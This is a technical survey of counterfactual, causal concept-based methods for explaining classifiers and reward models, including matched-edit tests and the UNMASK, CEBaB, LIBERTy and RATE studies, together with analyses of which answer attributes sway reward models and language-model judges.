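The errors so far have been accidental, but a dishonest developer could also give detectors false names or withhold some of them. Chemmengath and colleagues assume that the developer is honest.

The two kinds of deception require different checks. An auditor can find a false name by running the detector on texts the auditor has chosen and labelled. A detector called "travel" that responds to something else will do badly on them, even if the developer reports high accuracy. The auditor therefore needs to be able to run the detectors, not just read a list of finished explanations.

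Testing the supplied detectors cannot reveal a missing attribute. The auditor has to decide independently which attributes matter and train detectors for them. These detectors can score the counterfactuals the developer has already produced, but the auditor should also generate new ones, since the original search may have avoided edits that involve the missing attribute. Generating new counterfactuals requires access to the classifier.

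## Testing whether the classifier uses the named attribute

A classifier may not use the attribute named in a label, even when raters agree that the edit changed that attribute. In an invented example, a classifier assigns the headline "Mayor visits new factory in Ottawa" to business. Replacing "factory" with "hockey rink" moves it to sports, the detector reports "+hockey", and every rater agrees that the new headline is more about hockey. But the edit also removed "factory", which may have been the only sign of business, and made the headline one word longer. It added a leisure building, sport in general and the particular word "rink" as well. Any of these changes could have caused the flip.

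Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because it combines the attribute with the words that express it. Some side effects are easy to miss. In BBQ, a set of questions that test language models for social bias, some answer options describe people, such as "The Latino teenager with server parents". *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) notes that editing the teenager's ethnicity can also rewrite the options, so that the same choice corresponds to a different option. It avoids this by calling the people "Person 1" and "Person 2".

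### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring a classifier's use of an attribute by how much its output changes when that attribute is changed. In their example, cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs. A good classifier may still learn to recognise bicycles without relying on cars, in which case editing out the cars barely changes its output for "bicycle". A method based on correlations could nevertheless identify "car" as a reason for the prediction.

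The *causal concept effect* of an attribute $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means adding the attribute to an input rather than selecting inputs that already have it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs.

Goyal and colleagues show the difference with a classifier that labels pictures of a single bar as vertical or horizontal. In the training pictures, 90% of the vertical bars are green and 90% of the horizontal ones are red. If the two classes are equally common, a perfect classifier answers "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones, a gap of 80 percentage points, even if it ignores colour. The researchers measured the causal concept effect by changing only the colour of each bar. The trained network's predictions didn't change, so the effect was zero.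 But TCAV, which measures sensitivity along a concept vector, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

For a single input $x$, *LIBERTy* defines the individual effect of changing an attribute from $c$ to $c'$. If the edited text is known exactly, it is

$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = f\big(x^{c \to c'}\big) - f(x)$$

where $x^{c \to c'}$ is the text as it would have been with the other value, holding fixed whatever the attribute does not influence. If adding hockey to a headline raises the probability of sports from 0.20 to 0.75, the effect on that headline is 0.55.

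A label attached to one prediction is a claim about the attribute's effect on that prediction, which can differ greatly from its average effect. For example, hockey could raise the probability of sports by 0.3 on half the headlines and lower it by 0.3 on the rest, making its average effect zero.

Both definitions assume that one attribute can change while the others stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues point out that this fails when attributes exclude each other. The result also depends on how the attribute is added to the input, since pasting a car into a photograph isn't the same as photographing a street with a car in it. For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to draw the same scene with and without an attribute. They warn that such a model can learn the correlations it is supposed to break, and draw cars when bicycles are requested.

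### Effects through other attributes

In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) drew a causal graph showing which face attributes influence others. In their graph, making a person "not young" also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. They then asked what would make a classifier stop calling two people young. Adding glasses wasn't enough for either person, but adding grey hair was enough for one of them, a man.

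The *total effect* of age on the classifier includes what happens because the hair turns grey. The *direct effect* is what remains if the hair and everything else stay as they were. A small invented calculation shows how far the two can differ. Suppose a classifier of job applications adds 0.05 to the score of a man and 0.30 to the score of anyone with a degree, and men among the applicants have degrees 20 percentage points more often than women:

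| | Classifier as described | Classifier that ignores gender |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of gender | 0.05 | 0 |
| Effect through degrees (0.30 × 0.20) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Total effect | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Most readers would take "−gender" in an explanation to mean the direct effect. The total effect also matters, for example to an employer who wants to know whether the classifier passes on an inequality in education. But reporting 0.06 as gender's influence on the second classifier, without saying how it arises, would suggest that the classifier reads gender from the application.

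Total effects also depend on the causal graph, which someone has to supply. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to set the direction of the arrows in their graph. An error in those directions would change the explanation even if the classifier stayed the same.

### A test with matched edits

To find out whether the classifier in the Ottawa example uses hockey, an auditor could take 100 new headlines that it does not assign to sports and add hockey to each, for example by mentioning a goalie, a puck or a league, without using the word "rink". For comparison, the auditor adds an unrelated topic, such as gardening, to the original headlines. These *matched edits* should change the same number of words in the same positions and read about as naturally as the hockey edits. The auditor then counts how many headlines the classifier assigns to sports after each kind of edit.

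Here are two invented outcomes:

| | Hockey edits that flip | Matched edits that flip | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 12 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 2 points | 4.4 points |
| Outcome B | 64 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 54 points | 5.7 points |

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary between samples of this size. With flip rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ headlines of each kind, treated as separate samples, it is

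$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

In outcome A, the true difference is probably between about −7 and +11 points, so the test gives no evidence that the classifier uses hockey. "Rink" or the loss of "factory" is then a more likely reason for the original flip. In outcome B, the range is about 43 to 65 points, so the classifier clearly responds to hockey or to something that comes with it.

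Outcome A doesn't prove that hockey has no effect. With 100 headlines of each kind and a background rate of 10%, the test has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 15 points or more. Reliably detecting a 2-point difference would take nearly 4,000 headlines of each kind. Comparing the two edits headline by headline reduces the standard error. If 8 headlines flip with either edit, 4 only with hockey and 2 only with gardening, it falls to 2.4 points, but the 2-point difference could still easily be due to chance.

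The choice of comparison also determines what outcome B means. A comparison with gardening edits can't show whether the classifier responds to hockey or to sport in general. If baseball edits flip 61 headlines, "+sports" would be a better label than "+hockey".

Yang and colleagues use real data to argue for such comparisons. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording one sentence in each question instead changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference of 0.8 points is about half its standard error if the two sets count as separate samples, so the 14.9% is weak evidence of gender bias, even though it looks like bias on its own.

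The main comparisons use a language model to paraphrase each text, changing about the same share of word pieces as the targeted edit, because longer edits probably disturb the output more. An earlier study using the MedPerturb benchmark had reported that language models were sensitive to patients' gender and to style. Repeating the analysis with these paraphrases as the comparison gave only 5 significant results in 120 tests. Chance alone would produce about six if each test used the usual 5% level without correction. The same procedure found a clear gender bias in the task of naming a person's occupation from a short biography, so it doesn't rule out every effect.

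Two of their recommendations would improve the hockey test: recording probabilities as well as flips, and checking the direction of each change. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change even though the answer doesn't flip. Direction matters because gender swaps and paraphrases could flip equally many answers, but the swaps might consistently change them in one direction while the paraphrases change them in both.

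A paraphrase adds no new content, so it controls only for rewording. This makes it the wrong comparison for some labels, such as "+hockey", which describes an edit that adds a topic. Yang and colleagues leave the choice of comparison to the analyst and compare it to choosing a control condition in an experiment.

Matching also works outside text. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) studied six networks that score surveillance video for unusual events. They represented each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, deleted part of the graph, and regenerated the video's features from what remained. Deleting the chains that lead to outcomes changed all six networks' scores far more than deleting the same number of random items, although both deletions altered the features by about the same amount.

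They also warn that a generator trained to make the two versions differ can create the contrast it is supposed to measure. When they trained one that way, the scores depended on how far the features had moved, regardless of which content was missing. CAT's search would be a bad source of test edits for a similar reason, since it uses the classifier's output to select them. Whoever writes the hockey edits shouldn't see the predictions, and the results have to include every edit, even those that don't flip a prediction.

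### Cues that a program can recognise

Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK method automates both the search for cues and the edits that test them. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. It proposed 625 patterns for the sentence pairs in MultiNLI (MNLI). Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

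A statistical filter then selects cues that are associated with a particular answer. It measures this association by the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of an answer with and without the cue. For example, 83% of the pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second are contradictions, so the odds of contradiction are almost 5 to 1. Among the other pairs they are about 1 to 2, which gives an odds ratio of 10. The filter corrects for the large number of cues tested and repeats the test on a separate 30% of the data. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten highest-scoring cues.

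To test which cues a classifier uses, GPT-4o edits the examples to remove a cue without changing the right answer. A line of code checks that the cue is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, works out the right answer for the edited pair without seeing the original answer. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback. The classifier counts as using a cue if removing it lowers the probability of the answer associated with that cue by more than 3 points on average, and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

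The table shows which of the ten cues each classifier used. The shifts, in percentage points, appear to be BERT's:

| Cue | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Average shift | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% overlap in vocabulary | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
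| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "is" or "was", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
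| "And" or "but", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

The evidence that neither classifier uses the last cue is weak. Removing the cue lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points, more than for two cues that BERT did use. But the cue is rare, and the test had only 27 pairs. By the paper's calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size, and that figure seems to assume a 5% significance level, not the stricter 1% that the test required. Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless interpret the result as showing that neither classifier uses the cue.

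The code for the cues gives another reason for doubt. Any pair that matches the last row has "never", "none" or "no" in its second sentence, so it also matches "negation in the second sentence", which both classifiers use. The edits removed overlapping cues together where possible. A shift of −7.4 is therefore about the size expected from BERT's reliance on negation, and the data can't show whether "always" or "every" adds anything.

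Of RoBERTa's other three negative results, the strongest is for "there" followed by "no". The model's predictions barely moved over 78 pairs, which is fairly good evidence that it doesn't use this attribute. The other two tests, with 75 and 47 pairs, were less decisive.

UNMASK compares each shift with zero and has no matched edits. This matters because the edited pairs come from training examples where the cue suggests the right answer. A classifier is usually confident about such examples, and a probability of 0.97 can fall much further than it can rise, so almost any rewording could lower the average. Some edits may also have changed the right answer. A reviewer who checked 50 of the inference edits found that five had drifted in meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely". If each of those five lowered the probability by 50 points, they alone would lower the average across the 50 edits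 by 5 points.

RoBERTa provides a partial control because it received the same edits. Its average shift was under 3 points for the three cues that only BERT used, so rewording and drift don't necessarily cause a large fall. There is also independent evidence about shared words from HANS, a test set built to mislead classifiers that rely on them. In three types of HANS pair, the words overlap but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. BERT was right on 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of these. After the researchers retrained BERT using the cues UNMASK had found, its overall accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%.

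None of the film-review cues, which were lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb", passed the tests. Five cues in one collection and eight in another had enough examples to test, and removing them shifted BERT's predictions by an average of only 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that sentiment words correlate with the answer because they express what the task measures. The edits had to preserve the review's verdict, so other signs of praise or complaint remained. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on a few particular words, but it could still depend on positive and negative vocabulary in general.

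The result was the opposite when the classifiers had to label comments from news sites as toxic or not. Both BERT and RoBERTa used all ten cues, with shifts of roughly 24 to 67 points. Several cues were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, and a classifier that treats these as signs of toxicity has learned a harmful shortcut. The largest shift came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are hard to call a shortcut because they express toxicity much as "terrible" expresses a negative opinion in a review.

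Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of prompts with preferred and rejected answers. Researchers use it to evaluate reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. These are some of the cues they found:

| Type of prompt | Cue in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal of a request involving personal information | Preferred | 161 |
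| Safety | Apology | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Maths | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

The paper presents these as known biases of reward models but doesn't test a reward model on them. They are associations in a benchmark, and the MNLI results are a reason not to assume that a given reward model uses them. Some may not be spurious, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer. For precise instruction following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the filter.

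UNMASK can't test a label like "+hockey" because it requires every cue to be a short rule that a program can execute. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that topics and styles don't fit this format. A list of hockey words would miss a headline about "the Maple Leafs' overtime win" and would match one about a puck-shaped speaker. An attribute detector could replace the rule, but any errors it made would affect the check that the attribute was removed. For topics, people or language models have to write and judge the edits.

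### Which methods recover the effects

A benchmark can test whether an explanation method correctly estimates a concept's causal effect on a classifier's output if the true effect is known. For *CEBaB* (2022), people edited short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts, such as the food or the service. The change in a classifier's output between the original and the edited review is the reference effect, against which the method's estimate is compared.

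Two kinds of method did well on it. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, had a language model change the chosen concept while keeping fixed any concepts that could confound the comparison. They also tried *matching*, which searches a collection of existing texts for one that has the new value of the concept and otherwise resembles the original. The language model's edits gave the best explanations, but matching takes less computation because it needs no language model when it explains a prediction.

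*LIBERTy* reports the opposite, although Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart worked on both studies. Its texts are synthetic interviews with nurses about violence at work, medical forum posts and personal statements by job applicants. Each type of text comes from its own artificial world with known rules. A causal graph shows how at least eight concepts influence one another, and equations with random noise set each concept's value based on the concepts that influence it. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, following an outline and the details of an invented author. The texts average 300 to 350 words.

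To make a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same noise, outline and author. GPT-4o always outputs the most likely next word, so the rewriting adds no randomness. In one example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care, because gender influences department in the causal model. The reference effect is therefore a total effect, which includes the changed concept's influence through other concepts.

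*LIBERTy* compares methods on two scores, averaged over five models. Error distance measures how far an estimated effect is from the reference, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks two effects, for example whether education or age changes a prediction more. A perfect order-faithfulness score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
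|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted values of the concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Language-model edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept inside the network (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

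Language-model edits did no better than guessing at ranking the concepts' effects, and even the best method got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Such mistakes can hide an influential concept. The three concepts that most influenced GPT-4o's judgements of job applicants were work experience, education and race, but the best matching method listed age instead of race, and language-model edits listed socioeconomic status.

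The best method's lead depends partly on which models are explained. The method finds similar texts with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same answers as the classifiers. When the classifier is also a DeBERTa network trained on the task, the method's order-faithfulness is 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the next best method. When the classifier is GPT-4o, the scores are 0.70 and 0.68.

### Why the ranking reversed

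According to *LIBERTy*, language models did well on *CEBaB* because they, like people, make a small change to an existing text, so their edits agree with human ones, especially on short reviews. In the artificial worlds, the editor has to work out what else would have changed along with the attribute. An editor can't tell from a nurse's interview that a woman with the same history would have worked in intensive care, because that depends on invented equations the editor never sees.

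A test of different instructions fits this account. The researchers had another language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, edit the job applications under four prompts:

| Instruction to the editor | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the named concept | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Also keep every other concept fixed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Also keep fixed the concepts that influence it | 0.55 | 0.55 |
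| Keep those fixed, but let concepts that it influences vary | 0.57 | 0.54 |

In principle, the last instruction matches the reference, which is a total effect. *LIBERTy* calls it the best of the four and uses it in all the other experiments, but keeping everything else fixed scored better in the paper's own results. The editor probably got the knock-on changes wrong, so making none worked better. The main comparison may therefore understate what language-model edits can do, though 0.58 is still far below the 0.72 that the best matching method achieved on job applications.

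Matching also has an advantage here that it wouldn't have elsewhere, because the texts it searches come from the same artificial world as the reference counterfactuals, and GPT-4o wrote all of them. A matched text therefore follows the right rules and has the right style without either being built into the method. A collection of real headlines may contain none that resembles the original apart from hockey.

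Language-model edits can still be useful for testing "+hockey" despite the reversal. The matched-edit test measures the effect of hockey with the rest of the headline held fixed as far as possible, and small edits suit that better than they suit what *LIBERTy* measures. But their success on *CEBaB* is weaker evidence than it seemed, because an editor and a human annotator can make the same unintended changes. If both replace "delicious" with "disgusting" when they change the food, the benchmark can't show whether the classifier responded to the food or to the stronger word.

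### Can synthetic texts serve as ground truth?

*LIBERTy* argues that its worlds don't need to be realistic. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the classifier does, whether the classifier has learned real causes, invented rules or accidental correlations. The benchmark needs only precise interventions, which are possible because its makers wrote the rules. *LIBERTy* calls its references "silver" rather than gold because the texts are synthetic.

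The argument is sound for the concept values but weaker for the words. GPT-4o has to express each value in the text, and it sometimes fails. Thirteen annotators looked for the values and found 100% of them in the medical posts and 97.9% in the nurse interviews, but only 84.7% in the job applications. *LIBERTy* suggests that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive concepts more heavily. A classifier that reads only the text can't respond directly to a value that isn't there, so some reference effects may be too small.

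Rewriting the text can also change things that the graph doesn't mention. In the nurse example, the interviewer greets the original nurse as James, but in the second version the name disappears instead of becoming a woman's name. If a classifier responds to names or to the missing greeting, the measured effect of gender will include that response. Keeping the author and outline the same limits such changes but doesn't remove them. The annotators rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 as believable versions of the same text, which suggests the pairs are realistic but doesn't measure how much these differences change a classifier's prediction.

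For the matched-edit test, the researchers could change a detail that the classifier should ignore, such as the author's hobby, regenerate the texts and measure how much the predictions change. Concept effects no larger than that change would be too close to the noise to use for ranking explanation methods.

In *LIBERTy*, changing gender in the nurse interviews moved the predictions of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 much less than those of networks trained on the artificial data. *LIBERTy* suggests that developers trained these language models to ignore demographic details. But neither model had seen the artificial data, so neither could have learned that gender predicts violence in it. It therefore isn't clear how much of the difference deliberate training explains.

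Synthetic and human-edited texts have different weaknesses, so a method that ranks well on both is more trustworthy than one that ranks first on only one. Language-model edits have so far done well only on the human-edited reviews. The matching methods ranked in a similar order on both benchmarks, so their ranking relative to each other is more reliable than the comparison between matching and editing.

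## Naming the attributes that sway language models and reward models

A *reward model* is a neural network that scores answers to a user's prompt. Developers use it to score a language model's answers, then train the language model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. If the reward model gives extra points for length or flattery, the language model will probably learn to write longer or more flattering answers.

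Most reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have compared. The standard formula, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, turns the scores of two answers, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt $x$ into a probability that people prefer $a$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,a) - r(x,b)]}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. A 1-point lead gives a probability of 73%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of −5.6 means nothing by itself. A single number is a simplification, according to the lecture, because people's preferences depend on context, change over time and have several dimensions.

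A comparison between two answers works like a classifier with two classes, "first answer preferred" and "second answer preferred". To explain it, researchers can change one attribute of an answer, such as its length, politeness or hedging, and see whether the preference flips.

### Fifteen attributes and a rewriter

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use a list of 15 attributes. To build it, they showed GPT-4o pairs of answers with their scores and asked what might have caused the scores to differ. They then grouped similar suggestions and compared them with the aspects that existing datasets rate. "Verbosity" covers length, "appropriateness" covers politeness, and "assertiveness" covers how certain an answer sounds, so hedging lowers it. The list also includes helpfulness, harmlessness, correctness and whether the answer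 avoids the question.

GPT-4o also rewrites the answers. It first picks out the words that relate to each attribute. Then, for one attribute at a time, it edits the text around those words to make the preferred answer $y_+$ worse or the rejected answer $y_-$ better. The reward model scores each rewrite, and Jiang and colleagues compare it with the other original answer. With a prime marking the rewritten answer, the preference has flipped if

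$$r(x, y_+') < r(x, y_-) \quad \text{or} \quad r(x, y_-') > r(x, y_+)$$

In one example, a student asks for advice about school exams. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowered its score but left it ahead of the other answer, while making it encourage cheating put it behind. Both results are kept, because a rewrite that doesn't flip the preference also shows something about the reward model.

They tested three small reward models on three datasets. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a method found at least one flip by worsening the preferred answer and at least one by improving the rejected one:

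| Dataset | Polyjuice | Random rewrites by GPT-4o | Rewrites by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 26% | 22% | 69% |
| Helpfulness | 13% | 21% | 80% |
| HelpSteer2 | n/a | 4% | 33% |

The comparison favours the attribute method, since only its prompt asks for a better or worse answer. That instruction also makes the labels less certain. For example, the prompt tells GPT-4o to make the answer less clear and also a worse response to the question. If the preference then flips, the reward model may be reacting to the general drop in quality rather than to clarity.

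An experiment with the prompt suggests how strong this effect can be. When the prompt included the instruction to edit around the chosen words, 74% of helpfulness comparisons had at least one rewrite of each answer that did not flip the preference. When the researchers removed that instruction, the share fell to 13%. Even with the instruction, the edits were fairly large, with an average word-level edit distance of 0.61 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness, where 0 means no change.

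For each attribute, the team then counted how often its rewrites flipped the preference. On the harmlessness data, a reward model called v2 was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding the question, and its ranking of the attributes differed from those of the other two models. This supports the method, because only v2 had trained on this dataset.

Flip rates are harder to compare between models, because they also depend on the original gap in scores. An edit that lowers an answer's score by 1 point flips the preference if the answer led by 0.5, but not if it led by 2. In one comparison, the preferred answer declined to give private details about a phone number, and the rejected one tried to find its owner. Edits to five attributes, including politeness and assertiveness, flipped v1's preference. Only edits to sensitivity (whether the answer involves private information)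 and informativeness flipped v2's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that v2's preference has a more trustworthy basis. But other edits lowered v2's score too, so v2 may have started with a larger gap relative to how much the edits changed its scores.

Ranking the attributes by how often they flip the preference gives a different order when the edits worsen the preferred answer than when they improve the rejected one. The agreement between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.03 and 0.49. A statement such as "this reward model is sensitive to clarity" should therefore specify whether clarity was added or removed.

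The most concrete finding began with a single odd case. A rewrite had inserted "the hell" into a polite answer, and the score rose. The researchers collected 110 similar answers, which typically avoid a harmful request by asking something like "What do you mean?", and compared each with its rude version:

| Reward model | Rude version preferred |
|---|---|
| pythia (1.4 billion parameters) | 75% |
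| v2 (0.4 billion) | 56% |
| v1 (0.4 billion) | 51% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias (8 billion) | 30% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 15% |

With 110 comparisons, the results for v1 and v2 are about what they would be if rudeness had no effect. Pythia's 75% is well above that, so it probably rewards the rude wording or something that came with it.

### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o often tidies up the rest of the text when it changes one attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by having GPT-4o rewrite the answer a second time. The paper estimates an attribute's average causal effect on the score rather than explaining individual preferences.

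Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for politeness and subtracts 2 for typing errors. A polite answer with errors goes through two rewrites, first to make it impolite and then to make it polite again. GPT-4o corrects the errors without being asked:

| Version | Polite | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| First rewrite | No | No | 0 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | 1 |

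The original scores 1 point less than the first rewrite, which suggests that politeness lowers the score. The second rewrite scores 1 point more than the first, which is the true effect of politeness. Both rewrites have had their errors corrected, so the effect of those corrections cancels out when the two are compared.

In general, let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the attribute if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. The estimated effect for one answer is

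$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\[4pt] R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. RATE averages $\delta$ over many answers.

To test this, Reber and colleagues used an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made it start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer, zero. As the researchers added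 more errors to these reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

Their proof that the errors cancel on average needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the attribute. The politeness example shows what happens when either fails:

- **The side effect depends on the direction.** If GPT-4o also makes answers longer whenever it makes them polite, and the extra length earns 0.5 points, RATE estimates 1.5 instead of 1.
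- **The side effect interacts with the attribute.** If the reward model gives 1 point for politeness in clean text but only 0.2 in text full of errors, the true effect for the original answer is 0.2. RATE estimates 1, because it compares two clean texts.

Side effects that build up with each rewrite cause a different problem. If each rewrite adds polish worth 0.3 points, the twice-rewritten text gains 0.6 and the once-rewritten text gains 0.3. The estimate is therefore 0.3 too high for answers that originally had the attribute and 0.3 too low for those that lacked it. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size, but not in an estimate for either group alone.

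An attribute also has to make sense for the text. When asked to express negative sentiment about folding clothes, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Original labels can also be wrong. One answer labelled negative called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup and scored 0.100. The positive rewrite called it "wonderful" and scored 0.102, and the second rewrite called it "disappointing" and scored 0.051. Comparing the original with the first rewrite shows almost no effect of sentiment, because the original was already positive. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and shows an effect of 0.052.

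Reber and colleagues found that length had much smaller effects on the scores of leading reward models than a naive comparison of average scores for long and short answers showed. They suggest that reward models' well-known bias toward long answers may be mainly a product of that comparison. Llama-3-OffsetBias, designed to reduce such biases, improved less on length than the naive comparison suggests.

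One RATE example suggests caution about the estimated effect of length. A short list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. The longer rewrite scored 0.174, and the version that GPT-4o then shortened scored 0.163, so RATE estimates the effect of length at 0.010 points instead of 0.040. Part of the difference may come from tidier writing. But the first item in the shortened version is still longer than in the original and includes an added remark about compact devices. If GPT-4o often removes less text than it added, RATE compares two fairly long answers and underestimates the effect. Checking the word counts of all the rewrites would show how common this is.

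### When a language model proposes the attributes

An explanation based on a list of 15 attributes can't include an influence that nobody thought of. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025) use a language model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, to generate attributes from batches of preferred and rejected answers. They do this for eight kinds of question, including law, food, travel and software, and merge attributes that mean the same thing.

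Gemini then compares each pair of answers on each relevant attribute. The result $x_j$ is 1 if the first answer fits attribute $j$ better, −1 if the second does and 0 if they are equal. A simple regression predicts which answer won:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_j (b_j + s_j^{(d)})\, x_j}}$$

The weight $b_j$ is the attribute's influence in all domains, and $s_j^{(d)}$ is the adjustment for domain $d$. For two evenly matched answers, a total weight of 0.1 raises the first answer's probability of winning from 50% to about 52.5%. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.

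Calderon and colleagues explained human preferences, two reward models and nine versions of language models acting as judges. The regression predicted about 66% of choices for people, about 70% for the reward models and 78% to 85% for the judges. Accuracy and factuality were among the most important attributes for GPT-4o but had no weight in the human choices, which came mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow. People favoured clarity, authority and confidence. The researchers suggest that voters can see whether an answer sounds expert but often can't check the facts.

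A weight of zero is weak evidence that an attribute doesn't matter. If accurate answers also tend to show expertise, the penalty tends to make the regression keep one of those attributes and drop the other. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the general problem. Options differ in many ways at once, so it's often impossible to tell from the choices alone which difference mattered. The paper's method pairs each preference described in words with a vector inside the model, and lets users inspect and edit what the model has inferred.

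The attribute scores may also reflect Gemini's overall preference for an answer. If Gemini tends to rate the answer it prefers as clearer, more helpful and more expert, the regression can predict Gemini's choice without explaining it. Six people checked the scores, and Gemini's labels passed a statistical test of whether they could replace the human ones. But a general impression of an answer can also influence how people rate its clarity.

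An intervention gives better evidence. Calderon and colleagues told language models to write answers with the four attributes that mattered most to a particular judge. They compared these answers with ordinary ones and, as a control, did the same with four attributes chosen at random. The table shows how often the judge preferred the guided answers to the ordinary ones, with ties counting as half:

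| Judge | Writer | Top attributes | Random attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 63.4% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 68.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 57.4% | 45.8% |
| QRM (a reward model) | GPT-4o-mini | 55.1% | 44.1% |
| QRM (a reward model) | Gemini-1.5-Flash | 50.1% | 36.0% |

The random attributes serve as matched edits, since both sets of instructions ask for four things. The top attributes did better by 10 to 21 points in every row, so something in the lists influences the judges. The test can't show which of the four attributes was responsible. Without the control, the first row would have exaggerated the effect, because even random attributes won 65.1% of the time.

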